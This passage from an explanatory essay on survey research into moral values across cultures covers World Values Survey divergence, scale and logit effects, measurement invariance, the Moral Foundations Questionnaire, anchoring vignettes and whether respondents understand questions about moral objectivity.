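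The coders found evidence that the Hopi, one of the 60 societies, value five of the seven behaviours. The results could not have shown the difference that Brandt thought he had found among the Hopi, because none of the seven categories covers how people treat birds.

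## Repeated surveys of values across countries

Curry and colleagues could learn little about change, because ethnographers, unlike survey researchers, seldom return to a community decades later with the same questions. The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has interviewed about 450,000 people in 105 countries over seven rounds, known as waves. Respondents say, for example, how far divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified, and which qualities children should learn. The organisers draw a new sample of adults for each wave, so researchers can follow a country over time but not an individual.

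### Measuring the distance between countries

To compare questions with different answer scales, researchers convert every answer to a number between 0 and 1. They then average the answers in each country. Suppose the averages for "divorce is justifiable" in three countries are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The standard deviation of these averages, here 0.22, measures how much the countries differ. Another measure is each country's distance from the median country, here 0.1, 0 and 0.4. A third measures disagreement within a country by the typical distance between individuals and their own country's average.

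A change in the standard deviation does not show which countries moved. Distance from the median identifies unusual countries, but a country that has not changed can become more unusual if the others move away from it. The spread within countries can stay constant while the countries move further apart.

Comparing country averages can also mislead about how much people disagree. Suppose 40 per cent of people in one country and 60 per cent in another approve of divorce, and the figures later become 30 and 70 per cent. The standard deviation of the two averages doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. But if the countries have equal populations, half of all the people approve at both dates, so two people picked at random from the combined population are as likely to disagree as before. The share of the total variation that lies between the countries has risen from 4 to 16 per cent, while the share within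 them has fallen by the same amount.

For the United States, Desmet and Wacziarg calculated the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree and the share of variation that lies between groups, as ProMarket describes. Most American disagreement over values is within social groups, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A similar index measures the cultural distance between any two countries in the World Values Survey, and *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* uses it to measure each country's distance from the United States.

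Measures based on country averages usually count every country equally, so Iceland affects the result as much as India. If several small countries moved away from the rest while India and China moved closer together, the standard deviation could rise even though far more people live in the two countries that converged.

All of these measures also assume measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whatever country they live in. They also assume that the pressure to give an approved answer has not changed.

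### Forty years of the World Values Survey

*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part in at least two waves. The survey has included 1,011 different questions, most of them in only a few waves. The researchers chose 40 that had appeared in all seven waves and that they considered broadly about values.

Countries' answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. On average, the standard deviation rose by 0.004 per wave, or about 0.02 over the period. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, puts the total increase at 28 per cent. The increase was much larger on some questions: 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of teaching children obedience. The other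 three of the seven questions that diverged most were about divorce, suicide and abortion.

All seven are closely related to what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group. The more closely a question was related to these values, the faster countries diverged on it (a correlation of 0.54). Jackson and Medvedev found no significant such relationship for secular as opposed to religious values. Their main result is therefore mostly about personal freedom, and a different set of 40 questions could have produced a different result.

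Average support for emancipative values rose in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but was stable in Asia and Africa. Some countries moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Richer countries were further from the global median than poorer ones. This relationship was clear in Europe but not significant in Asia or Africa.

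Disagreement within countries followed no general trend, but countries whose citizens agreed more with each other tended to have values further from those of the rest of the world. This was true of Sweden and Norway, and also of China and Ghana, where people had formed a consensus on different values.

Jackson and Medvedev also report that values converged within regions, because the relationship between two countries' geographic closeness and the similarity of their values strengthened from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. This is limited evidence, since the relationship could strengthen without any neighbours converging. For example, it would strengthen if European and African values drifted apart while the differences among European countries and among African countries stayed the same. Talhelm cites more direct evidence from the European Values Survey, in which members of the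 European Union converged between 1992 and 2011 while diverging from European countries outside it.

One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses had 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the last. Unusual newcomers would have increased the measured differences even if no country had changed its values. The researchers separated changes within each country from changes in the list of countries, and found that only the changes within countries explained the trend. They also repeated the analysis with the 54 countries that took part in at least three waves, the 32 in at least four and the 18 in at least five. Each time, the average distance from the global median rose by about 0.003 per wave. It also rose when they allowed for the similarity of neighbouring countries, a form of Galton's problem.

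Their strictest check compared the same 33 countries in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. The countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, by about 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, but did not diverge significantly after that. On the seven questions with the strongest divergence, most of the increase also came before the fifth wave, and differences stayed roughly level from then on.

New countries therefore probably did not cause the divergence, although they may have inflated figures like the 141 per cent, which compares the first wave with the last. The evidence for divergence is much better for the period before the mid-2000s than for the period since.

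### When the scale exaggerates divergence

A scale that stops at 0 can make countries seem to diverge when their underlying attitudes stay equally far apart. Suppose a country's attitude *x* can be any number, and the share of people who approve of something is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so that *x* is the logit of *p*. Two countries with attitudes of −3 and −2 have approval rates of 0.05 and 0.12. If both become more permissive by two units, their approval rates rise to 0.27 and 0.50. The gap in attitude is still one unit, but the gap in approval has grown from 0.07 to 0.23. Near the top of the scale, the same shift makes countries seem to converge.

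This could matter a great deal, because people in many countries say that homosexuality, prostitution and suicide are almost never justifiable, and the questions about these are among those with the strongest divergence. Jackson and Medvedev also used another method to put the questions on a common scale, a median split, which sorts answers into those above and below the middle one, and found the same trends. But the share of people above the middle cannot fall below 0 either, so this check does not remove the problem, and neither do the checks for changing samples.

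Converting some of their published averages into logits gives a rough idea of how much the scale matters. (For ratings of how justifiable something is, the conversion is only approximate, because an average rating is not a share of people.)

| Question and countries | Earlier averages | Later averages | Gap on the 0 to 1 scale | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality justifiable: Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.86 → 1.29 |
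| Divorce justifiable: Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35 → 0.59 | 2.00 → 2.78 |
| Children's obedience important: Australia, Pakistan | 0.39, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.49 | 0.07 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 1.48 |
| Children's responsibility important: Canada, Hong Kong | 0.53, 0.19 | 0.47, 0.52 | 0.34 → 0.05 | 1.57 → 0.20 |

The gap between Canada and Hong Kong on homosexuality grew by about 50 per cent, both on the original scale and in logits. The gap between Australia and Pakistan on divorce grew by 69 per cent on the original scale but 39 per cent in logits, so the floor of the original scale may account for part of that change. The gap between Australia and Pakistan on obedience grew on any scale that keeps the averages in the same order, because both earlier averages lie between the two later ones.

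The last row is an odd example of divergence, because the gap between the two places almost disappeared as opinion moved in opposite directions. Jackson and Medvedev cite these figures to show that growing wealth can affect values differently in different regions, and Talhelm uses them to illustrate divergence.

The researchers picked these few pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how much of the worldwide trend the floor explains. Because the data are public, someone could find out by repeating the whole analysis in logits. Even then, the answers don't establish that the logit is the right measure of attitude, so a result that appears on only one of the scales would remain ambiguous.

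### Modernisation theory and time lags

Modernisation theorists expected economic development to change values in much the same way everywhere. Early versions of the theory predicted that industry, technology and trade would make other societies resemble Western democracies. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart emphasised prosperity more, arguing that people who feel economically secure care less about obedience and more about expressing themselves. Welzel proposed that wealth and security lead people to adopt emancipative values, which then lead to democracy.

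The divergence since 1981 is evidence against the early versions but not necessarily against the later ones. Talhelm notes that Inglehart expected societies to move along "parallel trajectories" and doubted they would reach a single world culture in the foreseeable future. Societies might also follow the same path at different times, in which case they would first diverge and then converge. In the following example, approval rises along the same S-shaped (logistic) curve in two countries but starts 30 years later in the second.

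| Year | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1980 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 2005 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 2030 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 2040 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

A researcher with data from 1970 to 2005 would report strong divergence and might conclude that the two cultures were on separate paths. But the gap in logits is 3 in every row, so the apparent divergence is the scale effect again, this time over a whole transition.

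None of the published checks rules out a time lag. Using a fixed set of countries does not rule one out, because the two countries in the example are already a fixed set. The slowdown that Jackson and Medvedev found would occur if the gap were approaching its peak, but also if it had become permanent. In *World Value Drift* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson suggests that elites around the world are probably much closer to the Western trend than other people are, and that others tend to follow them eventually. Jackson and Medvedev themselves raise the possibility that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar have not been rich for long enough to become more secular.

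However, the simplest version of the lag explanation does not fit some of the data. Countries on a shared upward path should never move backwards, but Pakistan did on obedience. On homosexuality, Canada's average rose by 1.09 logits between 2000 and 2020 while Hong Kong's rose by only 0.65, so they were not on the same logistic curve. They could still be on some other shared S-shaped path. To test this, researchers would need to compare Hong Kong's recent change with Canada's when Canadians held similar views.

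*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a reply to Welzel in the *Journal of Democracy*, contains further evidence against a general rise in emancipative values. It covers countries with at least 15 years of survey data and divides them by whether Freedom House rated them "free" in 1995. Emancipative values rose in the free countries. In 29 of the others, the average score went from 0.35 in the first survey to 0.36 in the latest. Scores rose by 0.14 in Colombia but fell in eight countries, including by 0.09 in both Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan. Weighting countries by population did not produce an upward trend, with or without India and China.

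Welzel had published charts in which emancipative values rose in countries such as Bangladesh and Pakistan. According to the reply, his re-estimates turned declines in the survey data into rises because he treated every difference between young and old people as a lasting difference between generations, then added an automatic increase for each passing year. The dispute matters for predictions of later convergence. Countries will become more liberal as older generations die if young people keep their more liberal views, but may not if people grow more conservative with age. Researchers can check whether views change with age by comparing people born in the same years across successive survey waves.

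A long lag would still fit many of the flat averages, since a country near the start of an S-shaped curve hardly changes in 20 years. But a theory that allows lags of any length can fit almost any data. To make it testable, its defenders would have to say in advance when the lagging countries should start to catch up.

### Education and similarity to the West

If better-informed people tended to share values, we might expect educated people in different countries to resemble one another. Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna's *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026) uses World Values Survey answers from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, according to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026). (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) In 70 per cent of the countries, more educated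 people were significantly closer to Americans in their values than less educated people were. Russians with little education, for example, were very distant from Americans, while Russian graduates were much closer. Educated people were not closer to the Chinese, Russians or Indians. Income and social status were not associated with Western values in the same way as education.

White and Muthukrishna compared people with more and less education and did not follow anyone over time, so their finding is about present agreement. It also fits at least three explanations, of which only the first would be evidence for convergence under reflection. Education may give people information and practice in reasoning that lead them towards similar values. Schools may pass on Western values, which is how Muthukrishna interprets the result, since school systems around the world have Western origins. Or people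 who already hold such values may be more likely to go to university.

Talhelm mentions a reform that could help separate some of these explanations. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, so children born a few days apart grew up in the same economy but received different amounts of education. Comparing their later values would largely rule out the possibility that people with certain values choose more schooling, but it would not separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of transmitting Western culture.

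*Can education change the world?*, an earlier study of 139,991 people in 96 national samples, seems to conflict with this finding. It measured liberalization values with questions about religion, authority and self-expression. According to its full title, education "amplifies differences in liberalization values" between developed and developing countries. Both findings can be true. Suppose that in a poor country, less educated people score 0.2 on liberal values and more educated people score 0.3. In a rich country, the scores are 0.5 and 0.8, and each group is half the population, so the average is 0.65. The poor country's educated people are closer to that average than its less educated people are. But the gap between the two countries is 0.5 among the more educated and only 0.3 among the less educated.

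York University's *Globally, higher education linked to 'WEIRD' cultural values, York-led study finds* (2026) reports the researchers' view that cross-cultural studies should recruit beyond universities. Muthukrishna warns that comparing students in Nairobi with students in Toronto may greatly understate how different the two cultures are. But if education amplifies differences in liberal values, comparing students could overstate those differences.

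### Rice, wheat and modernisation in China

Countries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what caused their values to change, so Talhelm looked for divergence within one country, China. Growing rice in paddies took more labour than growing wheat and forced farmers to share irrigation systems, which he thinks made the rice regions more collectivist. If modernisation erased such differences, they should have shrunk as China's GDP per person grew from about $100 to $10,000 between 1982 and 2020.

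Talhelm compared the share of each province's farmland historically used for rice with a census-based index of collectivism, which draws on measures such as divorce, living alone and living in three-generation households. The correlation rose from 0.18 in 1982, when it was not statistically significant, to 0.38 in 2020, when it was. His blog post *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* reports that it was not significant in 1990 either. Wealth does not easily explain the change, since the rice provinces began slightly richer and grew faster. Talhelm suggests that modernisation can give people more choices, which they use to act on the values they already have.

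The evidence that the difference grew is weak. With about 31 provinces, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.19 to 0.50 for the first correlation and from 0.03 to 0.65 for the second. Only the second correlation is significant, but that does not establish an increase. The overlap between the intervals does not rule out a change either, because the same provinces were measured at both dates. A correlation can also rise while the gap between rice and wheat provinces shrinks, if other differences between provinces shrink faster.

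The index also does not fit Talhelm's theory well. He expects modernisation to have similar effects everywhere on behaviour that depends on money, such as living alone and divorce, and to amplify differences mainly in attitudes. Yet his evidence of amplification in China consists of behaviour that depends on money. Survey answers from the same provinces would test the theory better.

### Trends in moral universalism

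Another claim about moral change is that people have gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to all of humanity, which the philosopher Peter Singer calls the expanding circle. Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, looked for evidence of this in about 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. For each year, he took the percentage of words about care, harm and fairness, which he treated as universal values, and subtracted the percentage about loyalty and authority, which he treated as communal ones.

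The resulting score fell in all six languages, by two to three standard deviations between the first decade of the nineteenth century and the last decade of the twentieth. It rose again late in the twentieth century in American and British English, French and Italian. Jetter thinks this rise may explain why recent commentators believe the circle is expanding.

His results show the risk of extrapolating from a few decades, since a researcher who began in 1950 could have reported the opposite trend. But they are poor evidence that people came to care less about strangers. Like the word counts of Alfano and colleagues, his scores measure topics, not approval, and a word such as "justice" can appear in a book about one's own nation. The kinds of books that people published also changed over the two centuries. Even if the scores did track moral concern, a fall in all six languages would not show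 whether their speakers' values had become more alike, because the differences between the scores could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

Researchers can ask people directly how strongly they identify with all of humanity. *Beyond WEIRD societies* (2026) surveyed people in 45 countries and found stronger identification in less globalised countries and in those with a lower quality of life. We would expect the opposite if contact with the rest of the world were the main cause of universal concern. However, the study compares countries at one time, so it can't show whether identification weakens as a country becomes more globalised.

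## Finding out whether respondents understood the question

Comparing countries on a questionnaire such as the World Values Survey requires that people everywhere understand the questions in the same way. If researchers ask whether killing is ever justified, and most people in one country think of murder while most in another think of soldiers and self-defence, their answers will differ even if they would judge every particular case alike. Different interpretations can also hide a disagreement. Two groups may both say that children should respect their parents when one group means politeness and the other means obedience.

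### Translation

Researchers commonly check a translated questionnaire by back-translation. One translator puts the questions into the new language, another who has not seen the original translates them back, and the researchers compare the result with the original. This catches omissions and plain mistakes, but it can miss differences in how people use words that dictionaries treat as equivalent.

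The Chinese phrase *bu daode* is the standard translation of "immoral", and a back-translator would turn it into "immoral" again. But in a study published in 2015, the psychologist Emma Buchtel and her colleagues asked Chinese and Western participants for examples of immoral behaviour, and the Chinese participants were more likely to apply the word to uncivilised behaviour, such as spitting in the street. Western participants linked it more closely to serious harm. A survey that asked whether spitting is immoral could therefore find a large difference between people who dislike spitting equally.

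"Wrong" causes similar trouble because English uses it for both arithmetic mistakes and murder. A translator may have to choose between words for errors, sins and breaches of the law, and each choice produces a slightly different question. Researchers can reduce the problem by describing an act and asking what should follow, such as whether anyone should stop it or punish the person responsible. If two groups disagree about whether the act is "wrong" but agree on these answers, they probably differ only in how they understand the word.

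### Disagreeing while meaning different things

The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. The islanders have a word for praising people, much like his "good". But they apply it to bold people who collect many scalps, and he applies it to the meek and gentle. Hare thought the two sides obviously disagree and inferred that they must mean the same thing by the word. If they meant different things, they would not be disagreeing, and both could be right.

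Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject this inference. They argue that people often disagree even though they mean different things by a word, because they are disputing how the word should be used, which Plunkett and Sundell call a metalinguistic negotiation. Nadia and Tom, the two voters on assisted dying, could have one about "pressure". Suppose Nadia uses the word only for threats, while Tom also uses it for a daughter's remark about the cost of care. Once they explain this, they can agree about everything the daughter said and about what each of them means. They may still argue over which use the law should adopt, because that decides who can get help to die.

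A difference in meaning therefore doesn't prove that a disagreement is merely verbal. Klenk (2021), in *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics*, suggests that many apparent moral disagreements are disputes about language in which people are looking for the best way to cooperate. That would be a defusing explanation, since they would share an aim. But people can also fight over a word because they want different things, as the missionary and the islanders do. To find out which, researchers can ask the question without the disputed word. For example, they could ask Nadia and Tom whether a doctor should go ahead after the daughter's remark. If both give the same answer, they differed only in vocabulary.

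### Measurement invariance

Psychologists usually measure an attitude with several questions and assume that each answer depends on it in this way:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The intercept is the average answer of people whose attitude is zero. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. Researchers observe only the answers and estimate the rest from how answers to different questions vary together. They then test for measurement invariance at three levels, each including the previous one.

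- Same structure (configural invariance): the same questions belong together in every group.
- Same loadings (metric invariance): a one-unit difference in attitude changes the answer by the same amount in every group.
- Same intercepts (scalar invariance): people with the same attitude give the same answer on average, whatever their group. Most methodologists require this before anyone compares group averages.

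Suppose two groups rate the importance of obeying one's parents from 1 to 5, and the average attitude in both is 2.5. The loading is 0.8 in both groups, but the intercept is 1.0 in one and 1.5 in the other, perhaps because its translation used a milder word for "obeying". The average ratings will be 1.0 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.0 and 1.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.5, which differ by half a point even though the attitudes are identical. If the average attitude in the group with the milder word had been 1.875, both groups would have had an average rating of 3.0 despite their different attitudes.

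Researchers can detect the shift if they also asked three other, well-translated questions about parents, because only the badly translated one would show a difference. But suppose that all four questions have a loading of 0.8 and that milder wording raised the answers to all four by half a point. No analysis of these answers alone could distinguish this group from one whose attitude was 0.625 higher (0.5 ÷ 0.8). This is the identification problem again, so a questionnaire can pass every test of invariance and still mislead. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, also concludes that invariance does not guarantee comparable measurements.

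### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Psychologists have often used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to compare moral values across cultures. It measures how much people value five "foundations" of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments and how much they agree with moral statements.

Researchers gave a 20-question version to students in 27 countries and could not fit the five foundations to the answers from any of the first nine countries they analysed. In each one, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations exceeded 1, which is impossible and suggests that the answers reflected fewer than five separate concerns. A revised model worked in six of the next nine countries, but when the researchers required equal loadings and intercepts across countries, its fit fell from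 0.87 to 0.62 on an index where 1 is perfect. A common rule of thumb allows a fall of 0.01. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the five-part structure did hold in 30 societies, but the loadings differed between WEIRD and other societies, so the usual standard would still rule out comparing their averages.

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with 36 new statements. It split fairness into equality and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). People who valued one were only slightly more likely to value the other (the average correlation was 0.21), so the old fairness score had mixed two different ideals. The team tested the new questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 countries. A translation company translated it and bilingual researchers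 checked the translations, except in Kenya and Nigeria, where people answered in English.

Exact invariance across 19 countries was unlikely, so Atari and colleagues used a more lenient method called alignment. It searches for a solution in which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal and a few differ a lot. By convention, researchers may compare averages if no more than 25 per cent of these differ.

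| Foundation | Intercepts that differed | Lowest country average | Highest country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 |
| Equality | 21.9% | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 |
| Authority | 16.7% | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 |
| Purity | 39.5% | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 |

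Loyalty barely passed and purity failed. The least consistent purity statement was about treating the body as a temple. Purity was also the foundation most closely related to a country's cultural distance from the United States, so the clearest sign of a moral divide between WEIRD and other societies comes from the least comparable scores.

The averages that passed the test may also be misleading. Japan scored lowest on five of the six foundations. Perhaps the Japanese respondents cared less about almost everything, or perhaps they were more reluctant to choose high numbers. That reluctance would lower all their answers together, so the test would not detect it. A rough correction is to subtract each country's average across the six foundations from its score on each one. Egypt's lead over Japan on loyalty then falls from 1.76 points to 0.31, and its 1.35-point lead on care becomes a 0.10-point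 lead for Japan. But if Egyptians really did care more about all six, the correction would remove that difference too, so the corrected scores can only compare how much each country cares about one foundation relative to the others.

### Does failed invariance rule out comparing countries?

Psychologists rarely test their scales for measurement invariance, and most of the scales would fail. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues examined 929 published comparisons and found that only 4 per cent reported a test. When they ran 174 tests themselves, the intercepts were equal in 26 per cent.

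Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that a failed test often has nothing to do with misunderstanding. The tests rely on how answers vary together within each country. If nearly everyone in a liberal country chooses the top of the scale for divorce, abortion and homosexuality, their answers hardly vary and so cannot vary together, however well they understood the questions. In a country where opinion is divided, answers to the same questions may be closely correlated. *Non-invariance?* therefore recommends checking whether national scores correlate with other things, such as democracy, as theory predicts. *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research* supports this explanation with evidence on attitudes to sexual freedom.

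*Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) disputes both the statistics and the concepts behind this argument. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* objects more specifically that scores can fit a theory's predictions because of a bias. For example, if people in rich countries were more willing to choose high ratings, scores on a scale of liberal values would correlate with wealth even if the values themselves did not.

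Two more recent papers make a similar point. *The mismeasure of culture* traces invariance testing to concerns about fairness when employers and universities select individuals, and argues that the standard is rarely appropriate for comparing societies. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on it, agrees that invariance should not be a requirement for comparison but doubts that correlations with outside indices are enough.

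Bratt compared simple national averages for social and political trust with scores that allowed for failures of invariance, using 11 rounds of the European Social Survey with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. The two were practically indistinguishable, although the simple averages could make the results look more precise than they were. This is reassuring about trust in Europe, but the same may not be true of questions about purity in Egypt and Ireland.

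Welzel and his co-authors also argue that averaging over many people removes most of the measurement error. That is true of random error, but a mild translation raises everyone's answer, so the half-point gap in the earlier example would remain even with a million respondents. Critics of invariance testing are right that a failed test does not establish that people misunderstood the question, but their alternative does not establish that people understood it. *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (2024) criticizes the standard test for giving no indication of why invariance failed. Finding out why usually requires more information from the respondents.

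### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can get this information by having respondents rate fictional people as well as themselves. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues introduced this method, known as anchoring vignettes, in 2004. In their best-known example, Chinese respondents reported having more influence over their government than Mexican respondents did over theirs. After the researchers used ratings of fictional citizens to correct for differences in how people used the scale, the order reversed.

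Suppose that researchers want to know how strict people are about honesty. The procedure has three steps.

1. Respondents rate themselves from 1 (not at all strict) to 5 (very strict).
2. They use the same scale to rate two fictional people. Ana tells white lies to spare people's feelings but never lies for money. Ben never lies at all.
3. The researchers ignore the numbers and record where each respondent stands in relation to Ana and Ben.

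| Respondent | Self | Ana | Ben | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 2 | 4 | Between Ana and Ben |
| Paul | 3 | 4 | 5 | Below Ana |
| Inés | 4 | 3 | 5 | Between Ana and Ben |

Ruth and Paul gave themselves the same number, but Ruth considers herself stricter than Ana and Paul considers himself less strict. Inés gave herself a different number from Ruth, but she also considers herself stricter than Ana.

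The correction depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way when rating themselves as when rating Ana and Ben. It fails if, for example, they are more lenient with themselves. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the descriptions the same way and sees the same amount of strictness in them.

The evidence on these assumptions is mixed and comes mostly from outside morality. Arthur van Soest and colleagues compared Irish students' ratings of their own drinking with the amounts they reported drinking, and found in 2011 that vignettes brought the two closer together. In the same year, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on older people in England, who had rated their memory and mobility, and rejected both. (A weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning.)

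Vignette equivalence is especially hard to assume for moral questions. Paul may have given Ana a 4 because he is generous with high numbers, or because he sees nothing dishonest in a white lie. The correction treats his rating as a quirk in how he uses the scale, but the rating could reflect the kind of moral view the researchers wanted to study. Vignettes are safer when people agree about how to classify the behaviour and differ only in how much of it they report.

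### The reference-group effect

People also tend to rate themselves by comparison with those around them. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity may feel generous in one town and ordinary in another. If everyone rates their own generosity against their neighbours', the average in every country will be close to the middle of the scale, however much the countries differ. This can also hide change over time, because people in a country that is becoming more generous will still rate themselves about average.

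In 2002, the psychologist Steven Heine and his colleagues proposed that surveys often failed to find the differences between Japanese and North Americans that specialists expected because people rate themselves against others in their own culture. They asked people who knew both cultures to compare themselves with either Japanese or North Americans, and the ratings changed depending on which group they were given.

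Some questions are more likely than others to make respondents compare themselves with the people around them. The successor to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire includes a statement about being empathetic towards people who have suffered, and respondents may judge their own empathy against that of their neighbours. Another statement, that the world would be better if everyone earned the same, is less likely to prompt this comparison. Researchers can also specify the comparison group, or use vignettes so that every respondent judges the same fictional people.

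### Asking people what they understood

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks someone to answer a survey question while thinking aloud, or to put the question in their own words afterwards. The researcher can also ask specific follow-up questions, such as what kind of killing the person had in mind. These interviews take time, so researchers usually conduct a few dozen before a survey to find and rewrite confusing questions. Moss argues that interviews also reveal details of people's moral views that fixed answer options cannot capture.

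Larger studies rely on comprehension checks, such as asking respondents to pick the correct paraphrase of a question. They may also ask respondents to explain an answer in writing, and coders sort these explanations into categories. Ideally, at least two people code every explanation separately, without knowing the study's hypothesis, and report how often they agreed.

Both methods can misclassify people. A respondent may pass a check by matching words, or may understand a question but explain their answer badly.

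### Do people understand questions about moral objectivity?

Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people think moral questions have objective answers, meaning answers that are correct whatever anyone thinks. The most common method is to describe two people who disagree, for example about whether it is wrong to hit someone just because you feel like it. Participants then say whether both could be correct or at least one must be mistaken. Researchers take "both could be correct" as a sign of relativism. Most participants give that answer on some issues but not others, so many researchers have concluded that most people are relativists about some moral questions and objectivists about others.

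In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) argue that most participants were answering a different question from the one researchers intended. Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, who had asked participants why someone might disagree with them. Goodwin and Darley meant a disagreement in moral beliefs, and they excluded only 7 of 102 explanations for misreading it. Bush and Moss recoded 100 of the explanations and judged that 41 per cent fitted the intended reading, 44 per cent did not, and 15 per cent were unclear. One participant thought that a person who approved of robbing a bank must have had extreme circumstances in mind.

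That participant's explanation does not require relativism. People can say that both sides are correct if they assume that others share their values but are picturing a different situation.

The gap between 7 and 44 per cent also shows how much the results depend on the coder. Bush coded the explanations himself, and he had a thesis to defend. Many explanations were also hard to classify. For example, a participant wrote that the other person had "misplaced his or her conscience", which could mean that the person had different moral beliefs or had failed to apply shared ones.

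Better evidence comes from non-moral questions. The philosopher James Beebe asked Americans about two people who disagree over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday, and 45 per cent said that both could be correct. The figures in China, Poland and Ecuador were similar. Only 8 per cent gave that answer about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. Few people can believe that Caesar both drank the wine and did not. Bush and Moss suggest that many participants meant that either person might be right, because nobody knows which one is. This would also explain why people choose "both" more often on controversial moral issues.

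Another team had asked directly whether moral questions have an "objectively true" answer. To test this wording, Bush and Moss asked 57 American adults what it means to say that moral truth is objective. After the two discussed their disagreements, one researcher judged three answers correct and the other judged none correct. Twenty-three people, or 40 per cent, gave an answer closer to relativism, such as that everyone has different views on what is moral.

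Errors on this scale could badly distort a survey. Suppose that 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another believe in objective moral truth, but 40 per cent of each group take "objective" to mean the opposite. The survey would find 58 per cent in the first group (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and 48 per cent in the second. The 50-point gap would shrink to 10, and the near-consensus in the first group would look like a nearly even split. Repeating the survey would not help, because people would misread the question in the same way each time.

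Other researchers have replied by improving the questions or reinterpreting the answers. Pölzler and Wright's *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019) reports a new study designed to address concerns about validity. Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues, which suggests that misreading alone does not produce the relativist answers. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe found that people sometimes say that two speakers disagree about a moral question but that neither has to be mistaken. Some respondents who choose "both" may therefore mean it, which fits Plunkett and Sundell's view that disagreement does not require incompatible claims.

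Bush and Moss see promise in teaching participants the relevant distinctions before asking for their views, but they note the drawback that the study then measures what people would think after some training in philosophy. This may be an advantage for research on convergence under reflection, since the training is a modest form of idealisation, but the results would no longer show how much people agree now.

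### Excluding people who fail the checks

Researchers often drop participants who fail a comprehension check. This removes noise, but it can also change whose values they measure, because people with less schooling and people answering in a second language are more likely to fail. Removing less educated people could make countries look more alike. Muthukrishna has the same worry about comparing only students.

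Suppose that half the people in each of two countries are highly educated. In one country the highly educated score 0.7 on some value and the rest score 0.6, and in the other the scores are 0.6 and 0.3. The national averages are 0.65 and 0.45, a gap of 0.20. If 90 per cent of the highly educated pass the check but only 45 per cent of the rest do, the averages among those who pass are 0.67 and 0.50, and the gap falls to 0.17. Researchers can restore the original gap by giving more weight to the less educated people who passed, provided that they have the same values as the less educated people who failed.

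Excluding participants can also increase measured disagreement. Those who misread a question or answer at random can obscure a real difference, as in the example about objectivity, and removing them reveals it. If exclusion leaves a more educated sample, it could also exaggerate differences in liberal values, as with student samples. The direction of the bias depends on who fails and what they think, so researchers need to keep the answers of those who fail. Atari and colleagues could not test for this bias, because their survey ended as soon as someone failed one of its three attention checks.

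A comprehension check can also favour one moral outlook. If researchers exclude everyone who attributes a moral disagreement to different circumstances, they will be left with people who attribute it to different values. They will lose fewer respondents if they explain the question again and let people answer again. Reporting the results with and without those who still fail the check lets readers see how much the exclusions affect the findings.

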